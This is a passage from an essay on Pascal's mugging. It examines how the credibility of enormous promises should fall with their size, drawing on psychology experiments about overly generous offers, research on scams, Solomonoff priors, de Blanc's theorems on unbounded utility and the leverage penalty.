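Still, a low correlation isn't enough to protect her. If the price is *c* and *N* lives are at stake, each counting as one unit, paying must change the probability by less than *c*/*N*, and the stranger chooses *N*. In his remark, Hanson doesn't explain why the correlation should keep falling as the claims get larger. The leverage penalty, a later idea, was meant to supply a reason by making a hypothesis less probable in proportion to the number of people one agent could affect if it were true.

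### A magician chooses his own number

The objection that the mugger would use the same magic to deliver any amount could undermine all of these replies. John Locke, whom Laplace quotes with disapproval, made a similar argument. Locke held that strangeness normally counts against a report, except when the event is supernatural and serves the purposes of someone with the power to change the course of nature. If such a being is at work, the extravagance of an event is no reason to doubt it. The same reasoning would apply if Bostrom's mugger were an Operator of the Seventh Dimension, as he claims.

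One commenter in the discussion of *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* argued that a probability for "any promise" is an average over the promises the mugger might make, so Pascal has to revise it when he hears which one it is. In the commenter's example, Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has magic powers and will keep any promise he makes at one in 10^30. If the mugger then promises to do an easy card trick, Pascal should think it about 80% likely that he will keep his promise.

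Pascal should revise his probability estimate, but the card trick is a poor example of why. As another participant replied, a man can do card tricks without magic. The chance that he does one *by magic* remains as tiny as before, so the example doesn't show that a larger promise makes magical delivery less likely.

Laplace's method gives a better test. Let *q* again be the prior probability that the mugger can and will deliver any amount he names. His naming *N* is evidence about whether he is genuine, and its likelihood ratio is the probability that a genuine Operator would name *N* divided by the probability that a fraud would. If frauds are more likely than genuine Operators to name a number that large, the ratio is below 1, and the probability that the mugger will deliver falls below *q*. The shared mechanism doesn't prevent this, because it determines only how hard the promise is to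 keep.

In Bostrom's dialogue, this could be enough to justify refusing. Pascal's figure for *q* is one in 10 quadrillion, or 10^-16, and the final offer is for 10^18 happy days in exchange for one. He should refuse if the probability of delivery is below 10^-18. To justify refusing, he therefore needs to think that a fraud is more than 100 times as likely as a genuine Operator to make an offer that size, which isn't an outlandish opinion.

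But if the mugger had said 10^30 days, frauds would have to be more than 100 trillion times as likely as genuine Operators to name that figure. Even if every fraud named exactly 10^30, Pascal would have to believe that a genuine Operator does so less than once in 100 trillion offers. He knows nothing about Operators that could justify such confidence. In Laplace's urn the corresponding belief was easy to justify, because an honest witness can announce only the number that was drawn, and the highest number is rarely drawn. A genuine Operator, however, picks his own number and may like large ones as much as frauds do.

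In a footnote, Hiller and Hasan give a further reason for suspicion by applying Bayes' rule to the mugging itself. Someone with transdimensional superpowers is much less likely to try to take Pascal's wallet than someone without them, so the attempt is evidence that the mugger has no such powers. On their view, his testimony shouldn't raise Pascal's confidence in his claims, whereas Bostrom's mugger says that "Trust me" must count at least a little in his favour.

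They are probably right about this, and it weakens the mugger's case by some factor, but that factor doesn't depend on the size of his offer. If a being with superpowers is a million times less likely than a common thief to want ten livres, the mugger can compensate by promising a million times as much, which is just as easy for him to say.

A commenter under Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* seemed to draw the opposite lesson. He argued that once the number is too large for the listener to check or imagine, it no longer matters, and she should treat the threat as either overwhelming force or a bluff. This is psychologically plausible, but if she can infer nothing from the number's size about whether the speaker is genuine, the speaker can still win by raising it.

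### Rewards for refusing

Even if the probability levels off, Pascal can ask what might happen if he refuses. Hiller and Hasan adapt the objection about rival gods to the mugging by introducing a stranger, who suggests that one of the mugger's companions might give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion days of bliss for turning the mugger down. Pascal can't see why this is any less likely than the mugger keeping his word. He has overlooked equally fantastic possibilities like this one because the mugger drew his attention only to the reward for paying.

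Hiller and Hasan distinguish this from ignoring small probabilities. Their Pascal accepts that a single car journey has only a tiny chance of making the climate worse, but he still counts it because the chance that the journey makes things better is smaller. The mugger then points out that he might knock Pascal unconscious at any of an enormous number of precise instants in the next few seconds, each with a minute probability, and asks whether Pascal should ignore them all and stay where he is. The stranger answers that moving away would lower each of these probabilities, so no matching set of possibilities cancels them, and Pascal backs away.

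It is right to treat many remote possibilities as cancelling out. One reader of Yudkowsky's post pointed out that typing the letters QWERTYUIOP might, for all anyone knows, cause immense suffering outside our simulated world. People type them anyway, because nothing suggests that doing so causes more harm than good. The mugger, however, has said which action brings the reward, so the possibilities still cancel only if his statement makes no difference to which of the two actions is more likely to bring it.

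One commenter objected to the point that people keep their word more often than chance. The commenter argued that if the mugger is telling the truth about his powers, he isn't a person in the usual sense, so generalizations about people may not apply to him, and if he isn't telling the truth, he has opened the conversation with an outrageous lie. The first reply was that a mugger with such powers would still be a thinking being who makes statements, and that the link between what such beings say and what they do is presumably weaker than it is for people, but still above zero.

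The evidence from the attempted mugging makes superpowers less likely, which lowers the chance of an enormous payoff whether you pay or refuse. But it doesn't restore the symmetry between paying and refusing, because it doesn't show that a being who *did* have superpowers, and had promised to reward people who pay, would be just as generous to people who refuse.

The numbers in Bostrom's story show how exact the cancellation that Yudkowsky demanded would have to be. Suppose Pascal gives a probability of about 10^-16 to receiving the reward if he pays, and nearly the same probability to receiving an equal reward if he refuses. If the reward is 10^18 days and the payment is worth one day, paying is the better choice when it raises the probability by more than 10^-18, which is 1% of the original figure. For a reward of 10^30 days, the two probabilities would have to match to within one part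 in 100 trillion to cancel.

Hiller and Hasan make a less precise claim. Their stranger says that Pascal has no reason to assign more total expected value to one side than to the other. He allows that some of the possibilities may be objectively more likely, and concedes that if the totals aren't equal, perhaps Pascal should take the offer. This is a defensible way to treat complete ignorance, but it is much less convincing once there is any evidence. Suppose the mugger had borrowed a livre from Pascal on several earlier nights and returned two the next morning, as promised. Those repayments would be poor evidence of magic, but they would be some reason to think that a man like this rewards people who pay him rather than people who don't.

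That would be more than enough for an agent who relies on cancellation alone. If the two probabilities start out exactly equal at 10^-16 and the mugger offers 10^30 days, she breaks even at a likelihood ratio of 1.00000000000001 in his favour. The larger the promise, the closer the required ratio is to 1.

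## How people respond to offers that seem too generous

Outside thought experiments, people sometimes refuse an offer because it is generous. Psychologists have seen this with offers of cookies and with job adverts, while marketing and fraud researchers have studied offers that people accept despite their doubts. In most of this work, people become more suspicious as the offer grows. Whether their suspicion rises fast enough to make them refuse depends partly on what they think they could lose.

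### Phantom costs

The clearest evidence that people refuse overly generous offers comes from ten experiments that psychologist Andrew Vonasch ran with Reyhane Mofradidoost and Kurt Gray, involving 4,205 participants in the United States and Iran. In one, someone offered strangers a cookie. Young (2024) reports in *Overly good deals put us off* that about 40% took it when it was free, but only 23% did when it came with two dollars. Offers of an ice-cream sandwich showed the same pattern.

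In RNZ's *Too good to be true?*, Vonasch says that some people who were offered money to eat a cookie wondered whether it was poisoned or whether somebody had spat on it, and others expected to owe a favour afterwards. He and his colleagues call these imagined drawbacks "phantom costs".

In another experiment, acceptance of a job offer peaked somewhere above the normal wage. Participants imagined that they were truck drivers looking for work online and read the same job description with different wages. The normal wage was $15 an hour. The University of Canterbury's *Sweet deals raise suspicions, Canterbury-led study shows* reports that pay slightly above normal made the job more appealing, but refusals rose when the pay was much higher.

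People are more willing to accept a very generous offer when they are given a reason for it. Without one, participants chose a $205 plane ticket over a $15 one because they imagined dangers such as frequent crashes. When the researchers added that the cheap flight had very uncomfortable seats, people became more willing to take it, according to Scientific American. The Institute for Public Relations' *Do people see overly good deals as too good to be true* reports ten times as much interest with the explanation. The low price had been evidence that something was wrong with the flight. The uncomfortable seats made the offer worse, but they explained the price without anyone having to suppose that the plane would crash. A stranger with unlimited powers would similarly need to explain why he wants a wallet.

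The doubt in the cookie experiment is of a different kind from Pascal's, although it looks like the maxim at work. The participants doubted the cookie, and none of them seems to have doubted that the two dollars were real. In the break-even formula from earlier in the report, their suspicion raises the price *c* and leaves the probability of payment, π(*N*), unchanged. Pascal knows his price, which is the contents of his wallet. He could add phantom costs, such as the risk that the mugger will hit him after taking the money, and at modest stakes that might be a good reason to walk away. But the worst the mugger could do to him in the alley has some fixed value, and the mugger can promise more than that, so phantom costs can't protect Pascal for long.

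### A car for $5,000

A newer experiment from Vonasch's university found that an overly generous offer made people suspicious but did not lead them to refuse it. Lebrun, Bartneck and colleagues (2025), in *People Perceive More Phantom Costs From Autonomous Agents*, asked 855 Americans to imagine buying a used car. The dealer listed it at $31,500, and similar cars usually sold for $30,000. Some participants read that the salesperson would take $29,900, and others read that the salesperson would take $5,000, with no explanation. The salesperson was a robot for about half of each group.

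The larger discount made people more suspicious of the car, the seller and the seller's manager, but also more likely to buy. The odds of buying were 2.8 times higher with the larger discount when the seller was human, and 7.5 times higher when it was a robot. Suspicion reduced purchases, but the appeal of the discount outweighed it. Lebrun and colleagues infer that phantom costs grew more slowly than that appeal.

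A simpler explanation for why buyers could be more suspicious and still accept is that the discount reduced the amount they stood to lose. If the car is worth $30,000 when sound and nothing otherwise, a buyer paying $29,900 needs to be 99.7% sure that it is sound, while at $5,000 a one-in-six chance is enough. The mugger's price stays the same as his promise grows, so the car experiment is a poor guide to how people would treat him.

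The comparison with the robot is closer to Laplace's point about witnesses with something to gain. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the human seller's self-interest at 5.3 and the robot's at 2.8. At the small discount, they were about equally willing to buy from either. At the large discount, the odds of buying were more than twice as high with the robot, so people seem to have considered the seller's motives mainly when the offer was strange.

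All of this concerned an imaginary car, and nobody spent any money. It is also unclear how reliable the original cookie result is. Lebrun and colleagues say in one place that their own earlier cookie experiment, with a human and a robot, reproduced the drop in acceptance, and in another that it did not.

### Exaggerated discounts

Shops make a promise closer to the mugger's when they print a higher "regular" price, which marketing researchers call a reference price, beside the sale price. The shop can enlarge the promised saving by printing a higher reference price, while the customer pays the same amount.

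Urbany, Bearden and Weilbaker (1988), in *The effect of plausible and exaggerated reference prices on consumer perceptions*, studied how buyers respond when a reference price is hard to believe. *Strengthening the Influence of Advertised Reference Prices* (2013) lists their work among studies in which reference prices improved buyers' opinion of an offer, and cites other research that found an effect on sales. *Reference prices in retail advertisements* addresses the concern that buyers respond well even to exaggerated or implausible claims. Its two experiments suggest that the response depends on the buyer's "need for cognition", roughly how much a person likes to think things through.

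*Consumer evaluation of reference price advertisements* reports two further experiments, which used plausible, implausible and highly implausible reference prices. When the reference price was plausible, information about other brands' prices influenced how people judged the offer. That information made no difference once the reference price was implausible, but the size of the reference price still affected people's judgments. This suggests that people did not simply ignore a price they found unbelievable, since making it even less believable would then have had no effect.

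People can become much more sceptical as a claim grows and still be swayed by the exaggeration. Suppose a coat is on sale for $60. If the label gives a regular price of $80, the claimed saving is $20, and a customer who believes half of it thinks she is saving $10. If the label gives $200, the claimed saving is $140, and a customer who believes only a tenth of it thinks she is saving $14. Her trust has fallen fivefold, but the shop has still gained by exaggerating. To remove the incentive to exaggerate, her trust would have to fall at least sevenfold, because the claimed saving is seven times as large. These figures are invented, but the same condition applies to the mugger's offers.

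### A small punt on a suspect letter

Fraud is the closest real equivalent of Pascal's mugging. In *The psychology of scams*, a report for Britain's consumer watchdog, the Office of Fair Trading, Lea, Fischer and Evans (2009) interviewed 30 people who regarded themselves as scam victims, 25 of whom had lost money. Some could see that something was wrong with the offer but thought it worth a try because the prize was so large compared with the payment.

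One man sent £12 towards a promised prize of about £5,800. He said he knew he wouldn't get the money, but that the £12 was "quite a small risk" by comparison. He didn't believe the letter, but he applied the lower standard of evidence that acting requires. On his figures, he would break even if about one such letter in 480 were genuine. His arithmetic was right, but he overestimated the chance, since these letters have no prize behind them. Lea and colleagues therefore recommend telling the public that nobody ever wins against a scammer, which addresses that mistake.

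He may also have been wrong about the price. Some victims sent more money because they had already sent some, and one recalled paying around £1,500. The Office of Fair Trading estimated that 3.2 million victims lost £3.5 billion a year, or about £1,100 each. Someone who expected to lose that much trying to win £5,800 would break even only if the chance of being paid were nearly one in five.

The interviews can't show how common this reasoning is, because Lea and colleagues recruited people who already saw themselves as victims. In a separate experiment, they mailed 10,000 imitation prize-draw letters to the public. The letters varied in whether the prize was very large or moderate, how official they looked, and whether they played on the reader's emotions. Half of the packages put a note explaining the research before the letter, and the rest put it after.

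The 422 people who replied after seeing the explanation first said they were more likely to respond to the scam if the prize was larger, an effect found mostly in those who had answered a scam before. Among the 525 who saw the scam first, the size of the prize made no overall difference. Lea and colleagues think the second group's answers are closer to real behaviour. Even so, fewer than one recipient in ten replied, and those who did all knew the letter was an imitation by the time they filled in the questionnaire.

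People would also respond equally to both prizes if their trust fell in exact proportion to the size of the promise, because the expected payoff would be the same, or if they ignored the figure. With only two sizes of prize, the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and inattention seems at least as likely for someone opening their mail.

Lea and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that victims reported putting more thought into scam offers than non-victims did. They suspect that the offers had drawn the victims in, whereas many non-victims throw such letters away almost unread. This habit has some merit, because a person who knows that unsolicited prize letters are nearly always fraudulent learns little from the details, and each paragraph she reads gives the sender another chance to persuade her.

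### Why a fraudster might want most people to disbelieve him

It is strange that fraudsters keep writing incredible letters if most people throw them away. Herley (2012) offers an explanation in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* He found that 51% of the emails on a website that catalogues scam emails named Nigeria as the source of the money, and another 34% named a different West African country. Many readers associate Nigeria with this fraud, so a sender who wanted as many replies as possible would claim to be from somewhere else.

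Herley's answer is that sending a million emails costs the fraudster almost nothing, but he then has to correspond with everyone who writes back, sometimes for weeks. He loses money on people who take up his time and then realize what is going on. Herley calls them false positives, like healthy patients flagged by a medical test.

Let *C* be the cost of pursuing someone who never pays, and *G* the net gain from someone who does. Pursuing everybody in a group is profitable only if the share who will pay is greater than *C* / (*G* + *C*). If 1% will pay, the net gain from each payer has to be more than 99 times the cost of pursuing someone who doesn't.

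The table compares two emails using invented reply counts. Pursuing someone who never pays costs $20, and each victim brings in a net $2,000.

| | Plausible story | Outlandish story |
|---|---|---|
| People who reply | 10,000 | 100 |
| Repliers who eventually pay | 50 | 30 |
| Net gain from those who pay | $100,000 | $60,000 |
| Cost of pursuing the others | $199,000 | $1,400 |
| Result | loss of $99,000 | profit of $58,600 |

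A plausible story finds more victims than an outlandish one but loses the fraudster money. Only one in 200 of the people who reply to it eventually pay. An outlandish story puts off nearly everyone who would have backed out later, and three in ten of those who still reply eventually pay. The fraudster can't tell directly who is credulous, so he writes an email that few other people will answer.

A fraudster has to be more selective as victims become rarer. In one of Herley's examples, a success brings in nine times what a failure costs, and the fraudster has a fairly good but imperfect way of telling promising targets from the rest. If one person in ten would pay, his best strategy is to pursue about 82% of those who would pay. If only one in a hundred would, his best strategy reaches just 34% of them. A tenfold drop in the number of people who would pay therefore cuts the number of victims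 he gets by a factor of about 24.

This is a model, and Herley doesn't test it against fraudsters' results. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that he has no data on which emails succeed. Nigerian stories may be common online because beginners copy an easy and familiar format, usually without success, while a smaller number of better-disguised emails make more money. Herley's counts of what scammers send fit that explanation equally well.

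If Herley is right, though, an absurd email is evidence of fraud for a reason Laplace didn't consider. Laplace's interested witness names the highest number because he hopes to be believed. Herley's fraudster doesn't mind if nearly everyone disbelieves him, whereas an honest sender with strange news would try hard to make it credible. The argument assumes that the first message takes little effort to send and that the conversation afterwards takes a lot. It therefore hardly applies to the man in front of Pascal, who has only one target and is already talking to him.

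### Refusing, and being right to refuse

These experiments don't establish how quickly the prior should fall as an offer grows. If strangers become half as willing to accept when an offer doubles, the sensible prior doesn't necessarily halve too, because willingness to accept depends on what people fear losing and how much they want the prize, as well as how probable they think it is. Even a clean measurement of the probabilities people assign would show only what they believe, which may be wrong. For example, the strangers who refused two dollars and a cookie turned down an offer that was presumably harmless, and the man who sent £12 paid for a chance that didn't exist.

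To work out how steeply people *ought* to discount generous offers, we would need to count how often offers of each size turn out to be genuine. This is possible, at least in principle, for wages, plane tickets and prize letters, and the rate for prize letters is already known to be close enough to zero to answer the question. Nobody has such a record for promises of a thousand quadrillion happy days, so the prior for those has to come from a general principle about which hypotheses deserve more credence before the evidence arrives.

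## Why favouring simple hypotheses does not lower the odds enough

The best-known principle of this kind is Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simpler of two explanations that fit the evidence equally well. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff published a version precise enough to assign a numerical prior probability to anything a computer could simulate, including a universe run by Operators of the Seventh Dimension. His prior works well for a promise of 10^100 lives but fails for much larger numbers that are still easy to name. This failure affects every decision an agent makes, even if she never meets a mugger.

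### Counting the bits in a hypothesis

Solomonoff induction treats a hypothesis as a computer program that predicts what the agent will observe. A hypothesis's complexity is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes those predictions, and each bit halves its prior probability. A hypothesis that takes 20 bits starts at about one in a million, the chance of writing its program by tossing a coin for each bit. The agent predicts what comes next by adding up the predictions of every program, each weighted by this prior and by how well the program has fitted the evidence so far.

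A hypothesis that takes few words to state can take a long program to specify. *Pascal's Muggle* (Yudkowsky, 2013) gives the example of lightning. "Thor did it" is easy to say, but a program that simulated Thor's mind would be much longer than one that ran Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism. Likewise, a program for the stranger's story would have to contain the laws of the outer universe he comes from and the state of mind that led him to make his offer.

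Suppose a mugger promises to save a googol (10^100) lives. Since 2^332 is about 10^100, the penalty for complexity offsets the promise once the hypothesis takes more than 332 bits to state. That is about 42 characters of ordinary computer text, and describing a whole outer universe would surely take more. If the hypothesis takes 400 bits and the price is equivalent to one life, the agent needs 68 bits of evidence to act and 400 to believe. Bostrom's mugger is easier to refuse, because about 60 bits of complexity offset his promise of 10^18 happy days. Yudkowsky also sees no difficulty with ordinary hypotheses about the visible universe, which contains about 10^80 atoms.

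The 332-bit boundary is approximate because a program's length depends on the programming language. Switching languages can change every length by up to a fixed number of bits, the size of a program that translates one language into the other. This matters for a promise near the boundary but not for the much larger numbers that follow.

### Huge numbers with short programs

A googolplex is 10 to the power of a googol. For a hypothesis promising a googolplex lives to have a prior low enough to offset the payoff, it would have to take about 3.3 × 10^100 bits to state, which is over 10^20 times the number of atoms in the visible universe. But a program needs only a few more symbols to specify a googolplex than a googol. If changing the stranger's promise from a googol lives to a googolplex adds 30 bits, the prior falls by a factor of about a billion, while the payoff grows by a factor with nearly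 a googol zeros. Raising the promise to 3^^^^3, the number in Yudkowsky's original story, would add a few more bits.

Most large numbers don't have this advantage. There are fewer than 2^322 programs shorter than 322 bits, so fewer than one in a thousand of the numbers up to 2^332 can have a program that short. The rest need programs nearly as long as the numbers themselves written in binary. For a typical number *N*, the shortest program is therefore about log₂ *N* bits long, and the complexity prior is about 1/*N*. This matches the earlier family of priors with an exponent *a* of about 1, where a larger promise gains the mugger nothing. A mugger who chose his number by rolling dice would face roughly this penalty, but he can avoid it by choosing a number with a short program.

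### Sums that never settle

Ignoring anyone who mentions a googolplex would not remove the hypotheses from the agent's prior. To calculate the expected utility of any action, she adds up its utility under every hypothesis, weighted by probability.

Adding up predictions in this way works because each is a probability between 0 and 1 and the weights shrink quickly. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* reports that the expected squared difference between the universal predictions and the true probabilities is finite whenever the environment is computable. Unbounded utilities can grow faster than the weights shrink, so their weighted sum may not converge.

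The St Petersburg gamble is the classic example of an infinite expectation. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes it as a 1/2 chance of 2 units of utility, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected utility, and there are infinitely many of them. A short program can run such a gamble, so the complexity prior gives a positive probability to the hypothesis that, for example, pressing a doorbell will set one off. The expected utility of pressing the doorbell is therefore infinite, but so is the expected utility of not pressing it, because another short program attaches the same gamble to *not* pressing it.

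Russell and Isaacs (2020) show in *Infinite Prospects* how an agent can lose money this way. Lin values every extra dollar equally and holds a ticket for a St Petersburg gamble paid in dollars. Stopping the gamble after *n* tosses would make it worth *n* dollars, so the full ticket is worth more to her than any finite sum. Someone offers her $100 to swap it for a ticket to an identical gamble on a different coin. She spends $50 on the round trip, but when she arrives she learns that the other ticket has paid $16. Her own unplayed ticket is worth more to her than $116, so she keeps it and goes home $50 poorer. The same would have happened whatever the other ticket had paid, because any payout would have been finite.

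### De Blanc's theorems

The mathematician Peter de Blanc proved that the trouble is general for a large class of agents. De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, represents the environment as a function that takes a whole number, the agent's input, and returns another, the result. The agent has tried finitely many inputs. He assumes that:

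- every computable function that agrees with the results so far has a positive probability;
- a program can calculate, from the description of any such function, a positive number below which its probability does not fall;
- the agent's utility, ignoring its sign, is always at least as large as some computable function that grows without limit.

Under these assumptions, the expected utility of any untried input is undefined.

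The proof uses a sequence that grows too fast for any program to compute an upper bound on it. Given a list of all programs, *B*(*x*) is the largest result that any of the first *x* programs returns on the untried input. Every computable function falls below *B* infinitely often. For each program that finishes, de Blanc constructs an environment that matches everything the agent has seen so far and, on the new input, returns a result whose utility is at least as large in size as the program's output. One of the first *x* programs therefore gives an environment whose utility is at least *B*(*x*) in size. The reciprocals of the environments' probabilities are bounded by a computable function, so *B* exceeds that bound infinitely often. Probability times utility is then at least 1 in size for infinitely many environments, and the sum does not converge.

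Making the complexity penalty steeper doesn't help. An agent could square the probability penalty, or halve the probability 2^*n* times for a program of *n* bits, and the theorem would still apply because a program can calculate the new penalty too. More observations don't help either, since the environments that cause the problem all agree with what the agent has already observed. De Blanc concludes that, for a computable utility function, expected utilities converge if and only if the function is bounded.

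De Blanc's *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009) extends the result to an agent that repeatedly acts and observes, and that assigns a utility to its whole infinite sequence of perceptions. If, for any given number, a program can verify that some of these sequences have utilities above it, the expected utility of every policy is infinite or undefined. If a program can also verify that some have utilities below any given number, the expected utility of every policy is undefined.

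De Blanc says his assumption about perceptions may be the most philosophically questionable one. It is like assuming that a person cares about her perception of her family but not about her family. The assumption also excludes the original mugging, because the stranger threatens people outside our universe whom the agent will never see. De Blanc thinks the argument may extend to other utility functions, but he doesn't prove it. According to LessWrong's summary of Pascal's mugging, people sometimes misread his work as showing that no agent with unbounded utility can be consistent.

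He suggests several ways out: caring about something other than perceptions, using an uncomputable utility function, considering fewer environments or, most simply, bounding the utility function. The uncomputable option works in principle. For example, if an agent's utility is the complexity of what it perceives, its utility is unbounded but its expected utility is finite. However, probably nobody wants only to perceive as much complexity as possible.

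His 2007 theorem also implies that anyone who changes the prior but keeps an unbounded computable utility function must either rule out some computable environments completely or let some probabilities fall below every positive minimum that a program could calculate from the descriptions alone. A prior that depends on the payoff's actual size can do the latter, because a program may run for an unpredictably long time before it outputs the payoff.

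### Probabilities that sum to 1

Probability theory allows these priors. It does require the probabilities of mutually exclusive payoffs to add up to no more than 1, and the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without limit, so an agent can't give every whole number *N* a probability proportional to 1/*N*. But this doesn't mean that probabilities must always fall faster than 1/*N*, or that a large enough promise always loses its appeal.

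In a related argument, *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* claims that if infinitely many possible offers each have a positive probability, those probabilities must add up to 1 or infinity, and that both totals are absurd. But infinitely many positive numbers can add up to any positive total. For example, 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … adds up to 1, and if every term is divided by 1,000, the series adds up to 1/1,000. The argument does show that infinitely many mutually exclusive payoffs can't all have a probability at or above the same positive number.

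The mugger's argument can still succeed if we favour simple hypotheses. Suppose the possible payoffs are 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and the payoff 10^*j* has probability 2^−*j*.

| *j* | Payoff | Probability | Payoff × probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1/2 | 5 |
| 2 | 100 | 1/4 | 25 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1/8 | 125 |
| 10 | 10^10 | 1/1,024 | 9,765,625 |
| 20 | 10^20 | 1/1,048,576 | about 95 trillion |

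The probabilities add up to 1, but each payoff multiplied by its probability is five times the previous product, so the expected payoff is infinite. The probability of a payoff *N* on this list is about 1/*N*^0.3, which falls much more slowly than 1/*N*. The tempting argument fails because the series of reciprocals diverges only by including so many whole numbers, so payoffs that skip most of them can have far higher probabilities. The complexity prior also favours a sparse set of numbers, those with short programs.

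Even a smooth prior over all the whole numbers can have an infinite expectation. If the probability of *N* is proportional to 1/*N*², the probabilities have a finite sum, but multiplying each by *N* gives terms proportional to 1/*N*, whose sum is infinite.

### What a finite expectation guarantees

A stronger condition does work. The payoff the agent expects before seeing any evidence must be finite. Let *X* be the payoff from accepting an offer, and suppose it is never negative. For a threat, *X* can be the harm that paying would prevent. Let *m* be the expected value of *X* before the stranger says anything.

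Payoffs of *N* or more contribute at least *N* times their total probability to *m*. They can't contribute more than the whole of *m*, so

P(*X* ≥ *N*) ≤ *m* / *N*

This is Markov's inequality. Similar reasoning limits the effect of any evidence *E* with a positive probability. The cases in which *E* occurs also contribute at most *m* to the total. When the agent learns *E*, she discards all the other cases and divides what remains by the probability of *E*, which gives

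expected payoff after *E* ≤ *m* / P(*E*)

The promised number doesn't appear on the right-hand side. If *m* is a thousandth of a unit and the price is one unit, the agent should refuse unless she learns something she had given a probability of at most one in a thousand. This is about 10 bits of surprise, whether the promise is a million units or a googolplex. If she thought there was a one-in-ten chance of hearing a stranger in an alley make this sort of speech, hearing it can raise her expected payoff to at most a hundredth of a unit.

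The agent must hear something surprising before paying is justified, but surprise alone isn't enough. The mugger could make his speech as improbable as he liked by adding fifty random digits, and that would loosen the limit. But a fraud is just as likely to recite the digits as a genuine Operator, so they wouldn't change what the agent expects to receive. Averaged over everything she might hear, her later expected payoff equals *m*. By Markov's inequality again, the chance that it will rise to *t* units or more is at most *m*/*t*. If *m* is a thousandth, she gives at most one chance in a thousand to hearing anything that justifies paying a full unit. These are her own probabilities, so she could still pay too often if she badly underestimates how often frauds make convincing speeches.

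The condition also supports the maxim as a rule for action. When the expectation is finite, the contribution from payoffs of *N* or more shrinks towards zero as *N* grows, so *N* × π(*N*) must too. The evidence needed to act is about *c* / (*N* × π(*N*)), which therefore grows without limit. An agent with a finite prior expectation must demand extraordinary evidence before acting on a sufficiently extraordinary promise, as well as before believing it. The condition doesn't determine how large a promise must be to require such evidence, or how fast the requirement rises.

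### Whether beliefs may be chosen to make decisions behave

Critics call this way of setting a prior dogmatic because it lets decisions shape beliefs. In Hiller and Hasan's example, Pascal changes his probability function so that he can keep his wallet.

The condition also requires the agent to be certain that some hypotheses are false. If accepting an offer had any positive chance of starting a St Petersburg gamble, the expected payoff would be infinite, so she has to give that possibility a probability of exactly zero. Bayes' rule can never raise a probability from zero, so she would remain certain even after seeing the coin, reading the rules and talking to previous winners.

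A worse problem is that the condition depends on what the agent values. In the table above, someone who values each payoff in proportion to its size has an infinite expectation. Someone who values only the number of zeros gets *j* units from a payoff of 10^*j*, so her expected utility is 1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + …, which adds up to 2. The two may agree about all the evidence, yet only the first has to change her beliefs to meet the condition. Caring more about large payoffs does not seem to be evidence that they are rarer.

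Defenders can reply that the dogmatism is narrow, because the agent has to exclude only hypotheses whose expected payoff is infinite. She can still give every particular finite promise a positive probability and raise it in response to evidence, whether the promise concerns vaccines, elections or even Matrix Lords.

They can also point out that Occam's razor has no better foundation. Someone who gives equal prior probability to every possible sequence of a hundred coin tosses will still think, after 99 heads in a row, that the last toss is equally likely to be heads or tails. She can't learn from experience unless she starts with a preference for some patterns over others, and experience can't justify that preference without circularity. If the need to learn justifies assuming simplicity, perhaps the need to choose justifies assuming a finite expectation. This is easier to accept on Leonard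 Savage's view, which derives a person's probabilities from her choices between bets, so that belief doesn't come before decision.

The comparison with Occam's razor is good, but Occam's razor is better supported than the assumption of a finite expectation. Many other assumptions would also make learning possible, so usefulness alone doesn't single out simplicity. But the predictions of Solomonoff's version of the razor approach the truth in any computable environment, whatever the agent wants. Assuming a finite expectation doesn't improve predictions. It only makes decisions possible, and a different utility function could do the same.

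Paul Christiano favours changing the utility function. His essay *impossibility results for unbounded utilities* argues that unbounded preferences conflict with very weak principles of choice. The argument uses a series of outcomes, each more than twice as good as the one before. With a baseline of 0, their values might be 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on. A lottery offers a 1/2 chance of the baseline, a 1/4 chance of the first outcome, a 1/8 chance of the second, and so on. Suppose we replace each prize, including the baseline, with a coin toss between the baseline and the next prize up. Every replacement is an improvement, since an even chance of 3 is better than a certain 1. But the new probabilities add up to the original lottery, which means the lottery is better than itself.

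In the discussion under the essay, several readers rejected the assumption that an agent must have preferences about every infinite lottery. One wrote that unbounded utility seems fine as long as extreme outcomes are sufficiently unlikely, and that probabilities with this property can keep it when new evidence arrives. This property is the finite-expectation condition, and the limit *m*/P(*E*) shows that the reader is right that it can survive new evidence. Christiano answered that his actual beliefs about how many happy people there might be already seem to diverge as a St Petersburg gamble does. If so, an agent like him can't adopt the condition without giving up some of those beliefs.

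Christiano himself quoted an older comment objecting that "the utility function is not up for grabs". A person who wants to live without limit and would always trade a little probability for enough extra years doesn't stop wanting this because her sums fail to converge. Russell and Isaacs also find most arguments for bounded utility "underwhelming", though they think something is wrong with preferences like Lin's. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) imposes a related restriction on AIXI, an idealized agent that uses a universal prior. AIXI's utility function must be continuous, which roughly means that events matter less and less the further in the future they occur. Without that requirement, an agent might always do better by waiting one more step before acting, and so have no best policy. If each step allows only finitely many actions and perceptions, a continuous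 utility function over infinite histories must also have an upper limit.

The same objection applies at least as strongly to beliefs, because they should depend on evidence in a way that desires need not. The need for a finite total is a reason to change either the prior or the utility function, but it doesn't determine which. The case for changing the prior would be much stronger if large payoffs were improbable for a reason unrelated to anyone's decisions. Hanson's remark that few people can affect a great many others suggests such a reason.

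## The improbability of being in a position to help so many

Hanson's remark was about what strangers claim they can do. In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky turned it into a rule about the agent herself. The rule, which he calls a leverage penalty, lowers a hypothesis's prior probability in proportion to the number of people she could affect if it were true.

### Counting who can be responsible

A few people may decide the fate of a great many, but most people can't, because there aren't enough people whose fates they could decide. Yudkowsky makes this precise with two limits. He counts people as solely responsible for an event only if the causal chain leading to it runs through at most ten people's decisions. He also assumes that each person's fate, in the relevant sense, is decided on at most ten occasions. The number ten is arbitrary, and any fixed number would do.

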